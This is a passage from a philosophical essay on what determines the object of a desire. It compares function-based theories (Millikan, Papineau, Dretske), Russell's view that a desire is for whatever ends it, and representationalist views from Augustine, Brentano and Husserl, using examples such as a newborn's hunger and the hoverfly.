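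Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's cannot distinguish pure desires from pushmi-pullyu representations. On these theories, a representation is always supposed to make its consumer do something, and on the pushmi-pullyu account this is enough to make it directive. Some condition also always explains why the consumer's response has been useful, and this is enough to make the representation descriptive. So every representation would both describe and direct, and this would follow from what representations are, not just from how animals happened to evolve. But one of the main attractions of the account was that it seemed to explain how purely directive states, such as desires, could have developed from simpler ones.

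One reply is that a representation has directive content only if it is tied to a particular response. Papineau has said that a state that is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour becomes purely informational. Artiga points out that this would at best explain pure beliefs. A state that is tied to a response still depends on some condition for its success, and so describes that condition, which leaves pure desires unexplained. Artiga doubts that the reply explains even pure beliefs, because working out what a belief describes requires considering some range of behaviour that the belief is supposed to guide, and that makes the belief directive again. A defender could say instead that only basic representations have both descriptive and directive content, but she would then need to find a difference between basic and more advanced representations that explains why their contents differ.

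Artiga's argument is a serious problem for Millikan's explanation of how desires evolved, but much less of a problem for her view of what desires are for. Even if thirst describes the body as short of water as well as directing a person to drink, it is still directed at drinking. This double content is not very strange for thirst, but it is much stranger for the desire to climb Everest backwards, which does not seem to describe the climber or the mountain at all.

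### Purposes that an animal does not represent

Millikan also has a general argument that some purposes must exist without being represented. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) starts from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work, about what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". For Millikan, to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it. A person might have this purpose because she has in mind a sentence that states the rule, but the sentence can guide her only if she takes it in one way and not another. If she needed a second sentence to tell her how to take the first, she would need a third for the second, and so on for ever. Millikan concludes that our most basic purposes must be ones we do not represent.

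Her main example is the male hoverfly, who spends much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to chase any female that passes. When he sees one, he turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line to intercept her. Millikan takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. The male first sees a female from about 0.7 metres away. She flies at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Because these figures hardly vary, he can intercept her by following a simple rule. The angle of his turn should equal the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he should turn through 60 minus 10 minus 180, or minus 130 degrees, where the minus sign gives the direction.

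Millikan holds that following the rule is one of the male hoverfly's purposes, because he has inherited a mechanism that survived partly because it made his ancestors follow it. He almost certainly does not do this calculation or represent the rule. A blind or crippled male still has this purpose, even if he can no longer turn as he should. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the correct angle, his position fits the rule, but he has not shown any ability to follow it.

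The rule is a means to the further purpose of catching females. Hoverflies achieve this far less reliably than they follow the rule, since they also dart after pebbles and distant birds. A male does chase anything that takes up about half a degree of his field of view, but Millikan denies that this is his purpose, because chasing birds did not help his ancestors to reproduce. Even a description that fits his behaviour perfectly need not state his purpose. If all hoverflies had a blind spot for images moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, a rule with an exception for those speeds would fit their behaviour better than the simple rule. But staying still at those speeds would not have helped any of them to mate, so the exception would not be part of the purpose. Similarly, someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic, or cannot cope with very large numbers, can still have the purpose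 of adding.

Learning can create purposes that no earlier animal has had. A rat that becomes ill after a meal will avoid foods that taste the same. If it has eaten soap, it acquires the purpose of not eating anything that tastes like soap, even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. A rat could even acquire the purpose of avoiding corn when it would starve without corn. Millikan extends the point to a circus poodle that rides a bicycle to get its dinner. She counts riding as one of the dog's biological purposes, however unnatural it looks, because the dog learned to ride through the same general mechanisms that got its ancestors fed.

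For Millikan a desire is a representation, so her example does not imply that hoverflies have desires about angles. She chose the hoverfly's rule because the fly probably does not represent it. The example is relevant to desire because something must also settle how an animal is to use its representations. On her account, a desire is for milk because of what the systems that use it are supposed to bring about, and a person need not be aware of this. She says that knowing what one means is not just a matter of apprehending the contents of one's own mind. Her account implies that Russell's jilted traveller could want revenge while sincerely believing that he only wants to see the world, and that someone could want milk without any other way of thinking about it, provided that the desire belongs to a system of representations that her brain uses in the right way. This leaves open whether purposes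 with this sort of origin belong to the agent or only to her biology.

### Dretske on desire and reinforcement

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) begins with the problem of what reasons add to an explanation of behaviour. A man goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is beer in the fridge, but events in his nerves and muscles seem to explain all his movements. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's answer with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This explains what triggered the movement, but not why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. The purpose may have been to cool the house or to let the dog out. Dretske thinks that what a mental state represents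 can help to explain behaviour in this second way, by explaining why an animal's brain has the connections it has.

In animals, learning can connect a brain state to a movement. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the brain state that indicates the light does not make the rat press. After repeated rewards, it does so because it indicates the light. In Dretske's view, the state so acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple kind of belief.

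This training works only if food is rewarding, and food is not much of a reward to a rat that has just eaten. Dretske explains this by treating a basic desire for a result as an internal state that makes that result reinforcing. While the animal is in this state, getting the result strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Hunger makes food reinforcing, and thirst makes water reinforcing. The rat's hunger therefore helps to explain why the light now makes it press the lever.

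Under this definition, the rat can desire food without having a concept of food, knowing that food is what it wants, or having eaten before. A newborn's hunger would be a basic desire for milk before her first feed, as long as milk *would* reinforce the movements that brought it. It does not matter whether the baby can reason about milk, so Dretske's account allows for unrecognised objects more directly than Papineau's or Millikan's. It also relies less on the past. Evolution presumably explains why hunger makes food reinforcing, but the definition refers only to what hunger does.

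Most human desires are more complicated, and Dretske explains many of them as products of basic desires and beliefs. A hungry man standing in front of a vending machine may want coins because he believes they will get him food. If he stops being hungry or learns that the machine is broken, he will stop wanting them, unless he has another use for them. With further beliefs, he could come to want a job or a bank loan in the same way. He has to be able to think about coins to want them, but the basic desire behind this one may be for something he has not identified. The same account seems to fit the woman who spent the evening alone and thought she wanted something to eat. She may have been in a state that made company reinforcing. Her false belief that food would help gave her a second desire, for food, which depended on the first.

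The man who wants his grandchildren to prosper after his death is a harder case. Their prosperity cannot reinforce anything he does, because he will be dead. He also doesn't have to believe that it will lead to something else he wants. Dretske could say that the man's basic desire is to feel confident about their future, and that this feeling can reinforce his behaviour now. But false good news could also make him feel confident, and it would not satisfy his desire.

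*Content, intention, and explanation* raises the further difficulty that, even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, his theory may not explain how the steps in a long sequence work together towards a goal. Lockery and Stich conclude that he has described a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology but a poor model of human thought. They are discussing his account of belief, but his account of desire seems to have a similar limitation, since it is far more convincing for the rat's hunger than for the grandfather's hopes.

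## The view that a desire is for whatever would end it

A hungry cat prowls round the kitchen until it finds food, then eats and goes to sleep. Russell proposed in 1921 that an animal's desire is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour like this. On his theory, the cat's desire is for food because food will end its restlessness. The cat needn't think of food, and it doesn't matter how cats came to have hunger.

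### Restlessness and quiescence

Russell was arguing against the view that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. On that view, someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects it have the same image of rain, and differ only in how they feel about it. Russell credited the view to common sense, but scholars have looked for a more specific target. Anthony Kenny thought it was David Hume's theory, and David Pears thought it was one Russell himself had held three years earlier. In *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, Najjar rejects both suggestions and thinks Russell was describing either a version of Alexius Meinong's theory of mind or a straw man.

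Russell conceded that logic could not refute the view, but he thought evidence from psychoanalysis and from animals made it hard to believe. People often say they want one thing while their actions lead to another. For example, people who hate wrongdoers have an impulse to hurt them, and so come to believe that punishment reforms criminals. He thought this explained why criminal law had always been harsher than a wish to reform criminals would have made it. In his view, most of these people had never noticed their vindictiveness, so they were not hiding it from themselves. We can often tell what an animal wants by watching its behaviour, which is all we can observe, so Russell concluded that its desire is a feature of its behaviour. This inference is weak, since a doctor can detect an infection from a patient's temperature without the infection being a temperature.

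Russell calls a sensation or other mental event uncomfortable if it sets off movements that tend to produce some change that will stop it. He distinguishes discomfort from pain, which he counts as one kind of sensation among others. A pleasant sensation or event sets off no movements, or only movements that tend to prolong it. Discomfort starts a "behaviour cycle", a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or another behaviour cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing about quiescence, a temporary state of calm. On Russell's account, the animal desires this result while the cycle is going on.

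The newborn fits these definitions well. Milk quiets her, so it is the purpose of her behaviour and she desires it. Russell described the basic element in desire as "a push, not a pull". Hunger drives the baby away from her present state, and she needs no idea of milk. Russell uses "purpose" to mean what ends the behaviour, regardless of past selection, so his sense differs from Papineau's.

If a desire is for whatever would end it, people cannot find out what they want just by looking into their own minds. Russell compared desire to force in mechanics, which he considered a convenient fiction for stating laws. The jilted traveller who decided that he wanted to see the world had a theory about what would calm him, and only experience could show that it was wrong. People seldom make this mistake about hunger because they have had much practice at ending it.

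Russell called a desire conscious only if it comes with a true belief about its purpose, so he disagreed with Freud about what needs explaining. To Russell, Freud seemed to assume that every unconscious wish was once conscious and then repressed. Russell accepted that repression happens, but he thought that all desires start out unconscious and that people usually fail to recognise them because they do not take the trouble to look.

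### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the best-known objection to this theory in his *Philosophical Remarks*. Suppose a man wants an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so that he loses his appetite. On Russell's theory, the punch was what he wanted, because it ended his desire. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Wittgenstein does not name Russell there but does in a similar passage of the *Blue Book*. If a desire is for whatever ends it, nobody could correctly say that she had wished for an apple but that a pear had satisfied her, because the pear would be what she had wished for. Yet people do say such things and are sometimes right. For Wittgenstein, a wish already determines what would fulfil it, even if that never happens, so whatever later calms the person can't change what she wished for.

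In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann distinguishes three things that Russell's theory treats as one. A desire can stop, as when someone gives up hope of getting spaghetti carbonara that day. It can stop in a way that leaves the person content. Or the person can get what she wanted, which may not make her content. A woman who wanted a ham sandwich may eat it and still be hungry, or wish she had chosen something else. The punch stops the man's desire without making him content, so Baumann thinks Russell could exclude it by requiring that whatever ends a desire also bring pleasure or relief.

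Russell could also require that the discomfort cause the behaviour and that the behaviour cause the relief. This excludes the case where a branch happens to fall on someone's itchy elbow and relieves the itch. It seems less effective against Baumann's other example, in which somebody secretly puts a happiness-inducing drug in a man's coffee. If the man drinks the coffee because he is restless from missing a friend, his discomfort causes the behaviour and the behaviour causes the relief, but he wanted to see his friend. False beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Russell remarked that people who long for universal admiration can get much of the contentment it would bring just by believing that they have it, though he added that this never quite removes the original discomfort. But a false belief might sometimes remove it completely, as when the man who wants his grandchildren to prosper after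 his death hears false good news.

Baumann sides with Wittgenstein about what a desire is for, but thinks Russell noticed something about how people think of their own desires. It would be odd to say, "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" According to Baumann, a rational person who believes that she wants something also believes that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. The grandfather seems to be a counterexample, since he expects to feel nothing by the time his wish comes true. Baumann could reply that the man at least finds this result worth choosing. That may be true, but it has little to do with Russell's idea that the object of a desire is what brings calm.

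### Russell's own argument against James

Russell had used essentially the same argument himself, so he might have seen the objection coming. Griffin found it in *Theory of Knowledge*, which Russell wrote in 1913. William James had held that a man's idea of his dog amounts to knowledge if it can lead him, through a chain of experiences, to perceive a jumping, barking, hairy body. Russell imagined setting off to look for his dog in the next street and falling on the way into a coal cellar that the dog had also fallen into. He has found the dog, but he did not know where it was. Griffin concludes that James has to distinguish intended from unintended results. This would require a theory of desire, which James could not easily supply in purely causal terms.

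Someone who wants to be with his dog gets what he wants if he lands beside it, so that version of the example does not count against Russell's theory. Griffin therefore supposes that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell would have to conclude that the man had wanted to fall into a coal cellar.

Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought his exceptions for death, accidents and new behaviour cycles protected him. Russell defined an accident as purely physical laws intervening to cause mechanical movements. He needed this exception because an animal that falls off a cliff may struggle until it hits the ground and then lie still, although it had no desire to land there. But physical laws are at work in everything an animal does. If a bottle of beer drops from a man's hand, it falls the same way whether he lost his grip or let go on purpose. We can call it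 an accident only if we already know that he wanted a drink. Bungee jumpers also fall much as a dead body would, although they want to fall.

New behaviour cycles are even harder to identify, and Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), thought this exception made Russell's definition unusable. In Griffin's example, someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. Until the end, this looks exactly like the behaviour of someone who wanted an apple all along. To say that an apple-seeking cycle interrupted a banana-seeking one, we have to identify the cycles by what the person wanted, whereas Russell meant to identify what people want by their behaviour cycles.

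Kenny saw an infinite regress here. To identify the first cycle, we would have to identify the one that interrupted it, which would require identifying whatever interrupted that one, and so on. Griffin thinks this goes too far, because we would need to know only where the second cycle began, not what it was for. But he doubts we could know even this. Periods of calm are no guide, since an animal may rest halfway through a hunt or go straight from one successful pursuit to another.

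Russell also said that the movements in a cycle *tend* to cause its result, which suggests that a desire could be for whatever usually ends behaviour of that kind. Looking for apples does not usually end in a punch. But this assumes that we already know which behaviour counts as looking for apples, and Russell needed to explain what makes it count. The proposal is also wrong about people who usually fail. If a police force fails to catch most criminals, it would follow that the police want them to escape. It would also follow that nobody could ever have wanted to build a perpetual motion machine, since no attempt has tended to produce one.

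The feeling of discomfort could settle what someone wants only if lacking a banana felt different from lacking an apple, which Griffin finds incredible. Adding a mental image of the object would bring back the kind of theory Russell wanted to replace, and Griffin argues that it would not work anyway. An image of a policeman may make a man hide in the shadows, wear disguises and drive through red lights until a real policeman turns up, but it does not follow that he wanted to be arrested.

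Some of these arguments show only that it is hard to find out what someone wants, which Russell would have happily accepted. He could say that the person at the fruit bowl wanted a banana because a banana would have ended the search if there had been one. Griffin thinks that appealing to what would have happened goes against the whole direction of Russell's philosophy at the time. Even if Russell had allowed the appeal, it would not have answered the punch example, because the punch would also have ended the search.

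### The defence from neutral monism

Russell's defenders can appeal to his wider philosophy. By the time he wrote *The Analysis of Mind*, he had accepted a form of neutral monism, the view that mind and matter are different arrangements of one underlying stuff that is neither mental nor material. *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* (1986), a dissertation at the University of Toronto, argues that his critics have ignored this and are mistaken to call his theory circular, too behaviouristic and suited only to bodily needs. Russell allowed that people can identify their feelings and sensations by introspection, and he gave beliefs a part in human desire. The dissertation concludes that his theory is adequate for animals and for simple human desires, but would need considerable elaboration to explain complicated conscious ones.

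The defence seems right that Russell was not a strict behaviourist, and Griffin agrees. It also gives Russell a reply to the punch example. Being punched hurts, so it replaces one discomfort with another rather than bringing calm. But a drug might remove an animal's hunger painlessly and leave it as calm as a meal would. To explain why the animal wanted food and not the drug, Russell would need a psychological law connecting its discomfort with food in particular, and his definitions do not provide one. Hunger is as simple as desires get, so this is a problem even for the limited theory the dissertation defends.

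### Whyte's appeal to reinforcement

Jamie Whyte's *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) adds the kind of reinforcement that Dretske uses to Russell's condition. Chandler's *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006) sets the account out formally. On this account, a desire is for a result if the desire causes an action, the action causes the result, the result ends the desire, and this makes the desire more likely to cause the same action in future. When a man who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some, his desire ends, and he is more likely to go to the fridge the next time he wants chocolate. Chandler contrasts this with sour milk, which can end a desire for food but does not encourage anyone to drink it when they are next hungry.

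Whyte can exclude the punch in the same way. Punching a man on his way to the fruit bowl will not make him keener to go there when he next wants an apple.

A drug that removes hunger is a more serious test. Hunger is unpleasant, and an animal might learn to repeat whatever relieved it. Suppose a hungry rat licks a dispenser and gets a drug that takes away its hunger and has no other effect. If the rat then becomes more likely to lick the dispenser when hungry, the drug meets Whyte's condition just as food does. It would follow that the rat's hunger is for the drug. Experiments would have to show whether rats would learn this, but even if they did, it would be more natural to say that the drug took away the rat's desire for food than that it gave the rat what it wanted.

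Getting what one wants may also be too disappointing to reinforce anything. A child sees her father drinking coffee and badly wants to taste it, but the first sip disgusts her. Her desire is gone, and she is less likely to reach for his cup again. By Whyte's condition she did not want to taste coffee, though she seems to have wanted just that. Russell could give a similar verdict, since he thought that when people get what they wished for and are still restless, the wish came from a false belief about some more basic desire. Perhaps the child really wanted to be like her father. But it is hard to believe that every disappointment involves a hidden desire.

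Whyte has another answer, because he applies his condition only to what he calls basic desires. He accepts that it cannot explain a wish to be cremated, since the person is dead by the time the wish comes true and cannot learn from it. He proposes to explain other desires in two steps. First, we use what the basic desires are for to work out the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them, because a true belief makes the resulting actions succeed. We then work out what the remaining desires are for, because each is for whatever its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. The child's desire might get its object in this way, from her belief that there is coffee in the cup. Whyte tries to avoid the circularity that worried Papineau by starting from desires whose objects he has explained without mentioning beliefs.

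Chandler argues that the steps do not connect. Whyte defines a belief's truth condition as the state of affairs that would make its actions succeed whatever desire it combined with. The belief that a shop is open may combine with hunger or with a wish to see a cousin who works there. To apply the definition, we must already know what both desires are for, but the wish to see the cousin is not basic. If the belief combined only with hunger, it could not help to explain any other desire. Whyte could weaken the definition so that only basic desires counted, but then the belief might mean only that the food counter is open, since that is enough for a hungry customer to succeed.

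Even basic desires do not always fit the condition. Whyte gives the example of a woman who wants cherries. If someone puts cherries in her handbag without her noticing, she has what she wanted, but this need not reinforce anything she did. If she eats convincing imitations, she may go back to the same stall although she did not get the real cherries she wanted. Whyte therefore says that a desire is for what would end it and reinforce behaviour in normal conditions. Conditions are normal, in his view, if the result would still have this effect however much the person's senses improved. With better senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag and would not mistake the imitations for real ones.

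Anandi Hattiangadi objects that deciding what counts as an improvement requires assumptions about what the woman wants, which would make the account circular. Whyte could define an improvement as any increase in her ability to tell things apart, but that definition seems too broad. With a much finer palate she might come to want only cherries of a particular sharpness, but that would not show that she wants only those now.

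### Ending a desire normally or by accident

Function-based theories can explain what is normal without assuming what the agent wants or imagining that her senses are better than they are. Hunger exists because it led animals to eat, which helped them survive. Blows, frights and illnesses must also have ended the hunger of many animals, but they do not explain why animals still get hungry. So the function of hunger is to get food, and a punch that ends it does so by accident. A dummy may soothe a hungry baby to sleep, but on this view the baby wanted milk.

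A drug that removes a rat's hunger without feeding it does not perform the function of hunger, even if the rat comes back for more. Papineau thinks that learning can also create purposes, so he might say that the rat's new habit has the purpose of getting the drug. But he could still hold that its hunger has the purpose of getting food.

Appealing to function also helps with desires that usually go unsatisfied. On the function-based theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a desire might have the function of causing a result without disposing the agent to do anything that would bring it about. Russell's theory cannot allow this, because it identifies a desire's object by what actually ends the behaviour, or at most by what usually does.

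Despite these advantages, an appeal to function replaces Russell's definition more than it repairs it. Russell hoped to discover what an animal wants by watching what it does, but its functions depend on a past that nobody can watch. And if function determines the object of a desire, it no longer matters whether the object ends the desire. If brain damage left an animal hungry however much it ate, its hunger would still be for food.

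What ends a desire can still be good evidence of what the desire is for, especially when we know nothing about its evolutionary history. If Russell's jilted traveller grows calm only when he hears that someone has jilted his former lover, we have reason to think he wanted revenge, even though nobody has established the function of his restlessness.

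## The view that a desire must be for something the agent represents

Many philosophers would say that whatever pushes an animal towards a thing it cannot represent may be a reflex or a drive, but is not a desire for that thing. They would think that Dretske and Russell get desire wrong when they allow that a newborn can want milk before she has any idea of it, and that Millikan does too when she says that a hoverfly has purposes it does not represent.

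### The principle that nobody wants what they do not know

In *On the Trinity* (Book X), Augustine was certain that nobody can love a thing he knows nothing about. He used "love" broadly enough to cover wanting. Medieval philosophers later had a maxim for the idea, *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, which means roughly that nobody wants anything without first knowing it.

Augustine argues that even a curious student, who wants to know something she does not yet know, loves something else that she already knows. A man who cannot read may want to learn because he knows that people use written marks to send words to friends far away. Augustine's most detailed example is someone who hears the word *temetum* and asks what it means. He knows that it is a word, and already sees how good it is that words let people share their thoughts. When he learns that it is an obsolete word for wine, he may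 decide that it wasn't worth remembering. A person who is curious about everything loves knowing, which is familiar to her, rather than the unknown things themselves. Augustine remarks that it would be more accurate to say she hates unknown things, because she wishes there were none.

These are good descriptions of curious adults, but Augustine assumed the principle and then explained away apparent counterexamples. His principle implies that the newborn does not want milk, because she has never heard of it or seen what it can do. He gives a function theorist little reason to accept this. His examples do suggest that very little knowledge may be enough for desire. The man who asks about *temetum* wants one definite answer, and he can think of it only as whatever that word means.

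Brentano reached a similar principle by classifying mental states according to how they are directed at their objects. Kriegel explains in *Brentano's Classification of Mental Phenomena* that a presentation simply puts an object before the mind, while a judgement presents it as true or false. Desires, emotions and pleasures belong to a third class, which presents things as good or bad. Wanting a beer presents the beer as good, and a state cannot do that without presenting the beer, although someone can contemplate a beer without wanting it. Brentano thought that people could want something without being moved to act, since they can wish for wings while knowing that they will never have them.

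Brentano also denied that there are unconscious mental acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*, he held that a person who sees a tree is aware, in the same act, of seeing it. He thought that what people call an unconscious mental state is a conscious one of very low intensity. Russell's jilted traveller would then have been faintly aware of wanting revenge all along. This fits the case badly, because the traveller's hidden desire was strong enough to spoil the East for him. Brentano could reply that the man's restlessness was strong while his idea of revenge was faint, but then the idea would not explain much of what he did.

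A function theorist can agree with Brentano that every desire is for something, and Millikan even counts desires as representations. But if a desire's function settles what it is for, the theorist need not accept that the object must appear to the agent, or that another mental state must present it before the desire can be for it.

### Husserl on drives without a clear goal

Brentano's student Edmund Husserl saw that instinct was a difficult case. In the *Logical Investigations* (1901), he agreed that there is no desire without something desired, and that a desire owes its direction to an underlying presentation. He thought it absurd to treat this direction as a causal relation. A painted battle of centaurs can please someone, although there are no centaurs to cause the pleasure. This is a good objection to a crude causal theory, but it has less force against function-based theories, since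 an item can have the function of producing something it never produces.

Yet Husserl acknowledged a difficulty in the "obscure drives or pressures towards unrepresented goals" that often move people, and in animal instincts that start without any awareness of a goal. He described these drives in two ways. A drive might be a mere sensation, like the pain of a burn. Husserl classed that pain with sensations of roughness or redness, and held that it is not about anything in itself, even though we can locate it in a hand and attribute it to a stove. Alternatively, a drive might be about something indeterminate. Someone who hears a rustling or a ring at the door has an idea of "something" before she puts it into words, and the vagueness is part of the idea. Husserl did not choose between these descriptions. He thought that each might fit some cases, and that the word "desire" might then simply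 be ambiguous.

On either description, the newborn does not want milk. She either has a sensation that is about nothing or wants something or other. The first possibility is hard to rule out. The second is less convincing, because if she wanted just anything, the corner of a blanket ought to count as what she wanted. Husserl could reply that her desire, though vague, still excludes the blanket. But if nothing in her idea of the object excludes it, something else must, and a function theorist could propose that the desire's function does.

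Husserl's own views changed. Byrne (2024), in *Husserl's Phenomenology of Wishing*, describes manuscripts from 1910 in which he set stricter conditions on wishing than before. A grieving mother who wishes her dead child back in her arms has to present the child as alive, value this, prefer it to her present situation and be aware that it is not so. The same manuscripts treat wish drives separately, as feelings of lack. In *The Origin of the Phenomenology of Instincts*, Byrne (2022) reports that interpreters agree that the late Husserl took instincts to be inborn strivings towards concealed goals, such as nourishment, that need no training or experience. So Husserl came to accept that instincts, at least, can have something close to unrecognised objects, though this leaves open whether such strivings are desires in the sense that the mother's wish is.

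### Desires and beliefs about means

According to Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states that move people to act. Most versions of this idea leave out the newborn, even though hunger moves her, so the idea helps the function theorist less than one might expect.

On the simplest theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a woman with a stutter would then want to stutter. The usual theory avoids this result by defining wanting something as being disposed to do what one *believes* will bring it about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, may go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks there are mangoes. If she couldn't represent mangoes, she could have no beliefs about how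 to get one, so her desire could not lead her to act. The newborn's sucking doesn't depend on any belief about milk, so on this view it looks more like the stutter than like Janet's trip to the shop. Some philosophers, including Patrick Butlin, who separates drives from desires, conclude that hunger is a different kind of state from desire.

The argument also raises doubt about a case in which the agent has all the ideas she needs. The woman who ate when she wanted company knew what company was and how to find it. But if wanting company consists in being disposed to do what one believes will bring it, it is not obvious that she wanted it, since she ate instead.

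Function theorists can answer that believing and being disposed to act are also not enough for wanting. Dennis Stampe's example, which the Encyclopedia repeats, is a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and who is so nervous about it that she becomes disposed to serve that way. She does not want to double-fault. A function-based theory explains this easily, because causing double faults is not the purpose of her belief. On the same theory, the lonely woman's desire can have the function of bringing about company even when a false belief sends her to the fridge.

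They can also accept, as Papineau does, that a desire and the beliefs that serve it must share a representation of the object, while pointing out that this representation can be very poor. A courier who is told to deliver parcel 40 and knows it is in the back room can deliver it without knowing what is inside. Similarly, a baby who has fed before might learn that crying brings *that* again.

None of this helps with the newborn's first feed. The argument shows that she lacks the kind of desire Janet has, but it would take a further argument to show that there is no other kind. Dretske's basic desires, which need no beliefs about means, may be another kind.

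### Schroeder's reward theory

Timothy Schroeder also connects desire with learning, but he requires the agent to represent what it wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder thinks scientists can discover what desire is by finding the common cause of its familiar effects on action, pleasure and, to some extent, thought. He takes this cause to be the brain system that releases dopamine, and holds that its output drives a form of unconscious learning. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, its brain represents the food, the reward system responds to this representation, and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever again. On this view, the rat wants food because a representation of *food* has this effect.

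On this theory, desire commonly causes action and feeling, but neither is part of what desire is. A creature that could never move or feel could still want things, so long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. Many people will find this hard to accept. Carolyn Morillo, who starts from much of the same neuroscience, identifies desires with episodes of pleasure and pleasure with the release of dopamine. Schroeder replies that pleasure is one of the reward system's effects. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system, and there is evidence that rats deprived of it can still enjoy tastes.

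Schroeder developed his theory from Dretske's but added the requirement of representation. Dretske's definition requires only that getting milk would strengthen the movements that led to it. Schroeder's requires that the baby's brain be able to represent the milk, or whatever about the milk acts as the reward.

This may not be much of an obstacle for the newborn, because her brain must be able to represent a thing, but she need not be able to identify it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers mentions reward signals about sugar and fat that travel from the gut to regions below the brain's cortex, and treats them as unconscious pleasure. If one of these signals represents sugar, a baby could want sugar in Schroeder's sense without being able to tell it apart from anything else. She could have the capacity for such a signal before her first feed.

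Schroeder's definition also assumes that some brain states represent food, without explaining what makes them do so. A function theorist could offer an explanation, but she would have to accept whatever object the brain turns out to represent, which might be sugar or sweetness rather than milk.

### What an agent can say about what she wants

Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Her example in *Intention* (1957) is a dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches at the door to reach it. She held that wanting involves both movement towards an object and knowledge, or at least an opinion, that the object is there. The dog has both, since it can smell the meat, but the newborn who turns her head and sucks has only the movement.

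With people, Anscombe thought much more was involved. Someone who acts intentionally normally knows what she is doing without observing herself, and can say why. If a neighbour asks a man why he is carrying a ladder across the garden, he can answer that he wants to mend the roof, without waiting to see where he takes it. Suppose a biologist tells him that people evolved to repair their homes because it attracted mates, and that attracting mates is what he wants. He can reasonably deny it. He could be mistaken, but his answer counts for a great deal, and it would be odd if facts about his remote ancestors were enough to show that it was wrong.

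Russell would have replied that people are wrong about their desires all the time. Sometimes they act with no purpose in mind. In an example of Rosalind Hursthouse's, someone scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival and may be unable to say what this was meant to achieve. Such examples limit people's authority about their own desires, but don't explain why they so often have it.

A better reply is that function-based theories are compatible with this authority. When a woman thinks "I want milk", her thought about the desire uses the same idea of milk as the desire itself. If a history of selection or learning makes that idea an idea of milk, it does so in both the thought and the desire, and she can be right about what she wants without knowing any of the history. The jilted traveller goes wrong because his opinion about what he wants does not come from the state that is making him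 restless. The newborn has no opinion about what it wants that a theory could contradict. Papineau would say that the man with the ladder has the short-term goal of a sound roof, so Papineau need not side with the biologist.

### Whose purpose it is

Millikan claims in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) that there is no interesting theoretical line between biological purposes and the purposes people have in mind. Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, argues that there is one, and draws it using the distinction in biology between proximate and ultimate explanations. The proximate explanation for a bird flying south in autumn is that shorter days affect its hormones, and the ultimate explanation is that its ancestors survived better by leaving before the winter.

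Suppose a woman sets her alarm for five because she intends to catch an early flight. In Smith's terms, her intention is proximately purposeful, while the neural mechanisms behind it are ultimately purposeful. Smith accepts that both plausibly have proper functions, but she denies that the intention is purposeful *only* because of its biological function. She concludes that the woman's purpose does not reduce to the purposes of her neurons. She thinks this holds even if we accept Millikan's derived functions, which would give the new intention the function of getting this woman onto this flight.

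The same distinction can apply to a newborn. Hunger evolved to get milk into babies, so that is the purpose of a mechanism inside her. Whether *she* has the purpose of getting milk would be a further question.

Millikan does not think there is a further question, because on her view a person's purposes are just the purposes of her parts and the ways those parts are designed to work together. Millikan also holds that the proper functions of conscious intentions coincide with their conscious contents. The woman's intention has the function of getting her onto the flight, which is what she has in mind. But Smith could grant that function and content coincide and still deny that one explains the other.

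Millikan's defenders would do better to argue that proximate and ultimate explanations cover different aspects of a single purpose. A banknote buys bread because the baker accepts it, but it is genuine because the central bank issued it. Similarly, an intention could explain what the woman does this morning, while its history explains why it counts as an intention to catch a flight. I find this a fair answer for intentions, though it is less help with the newborn, whose hunger has a function but no conscious content for that function to coincide with.

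González de Prado Salas argues in *Whose purposes?* that evolved purposes belong to lineages, the chains of ancestors and descendants, and not to individual organisms or their traits. That seems too strong for organs, since when one person's heart fails we say that *her* heart is not doing what it is for. Purposes that an animal acquires by learning also belong to it in a way that inherited ones may not, but a baby hungry for the first time has not yet learned anything about milk.

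### Whether experience settles what a desire is for

Some contemporary philosophers share Brentano's belief that mental states get their objects from consciousness. They hold that what a state is about depends on what it is like to be in it, or on its links to conscious states. On this view, a body that felt nothing would not want milk, even if evolution had given it a mechanism for getting milk.

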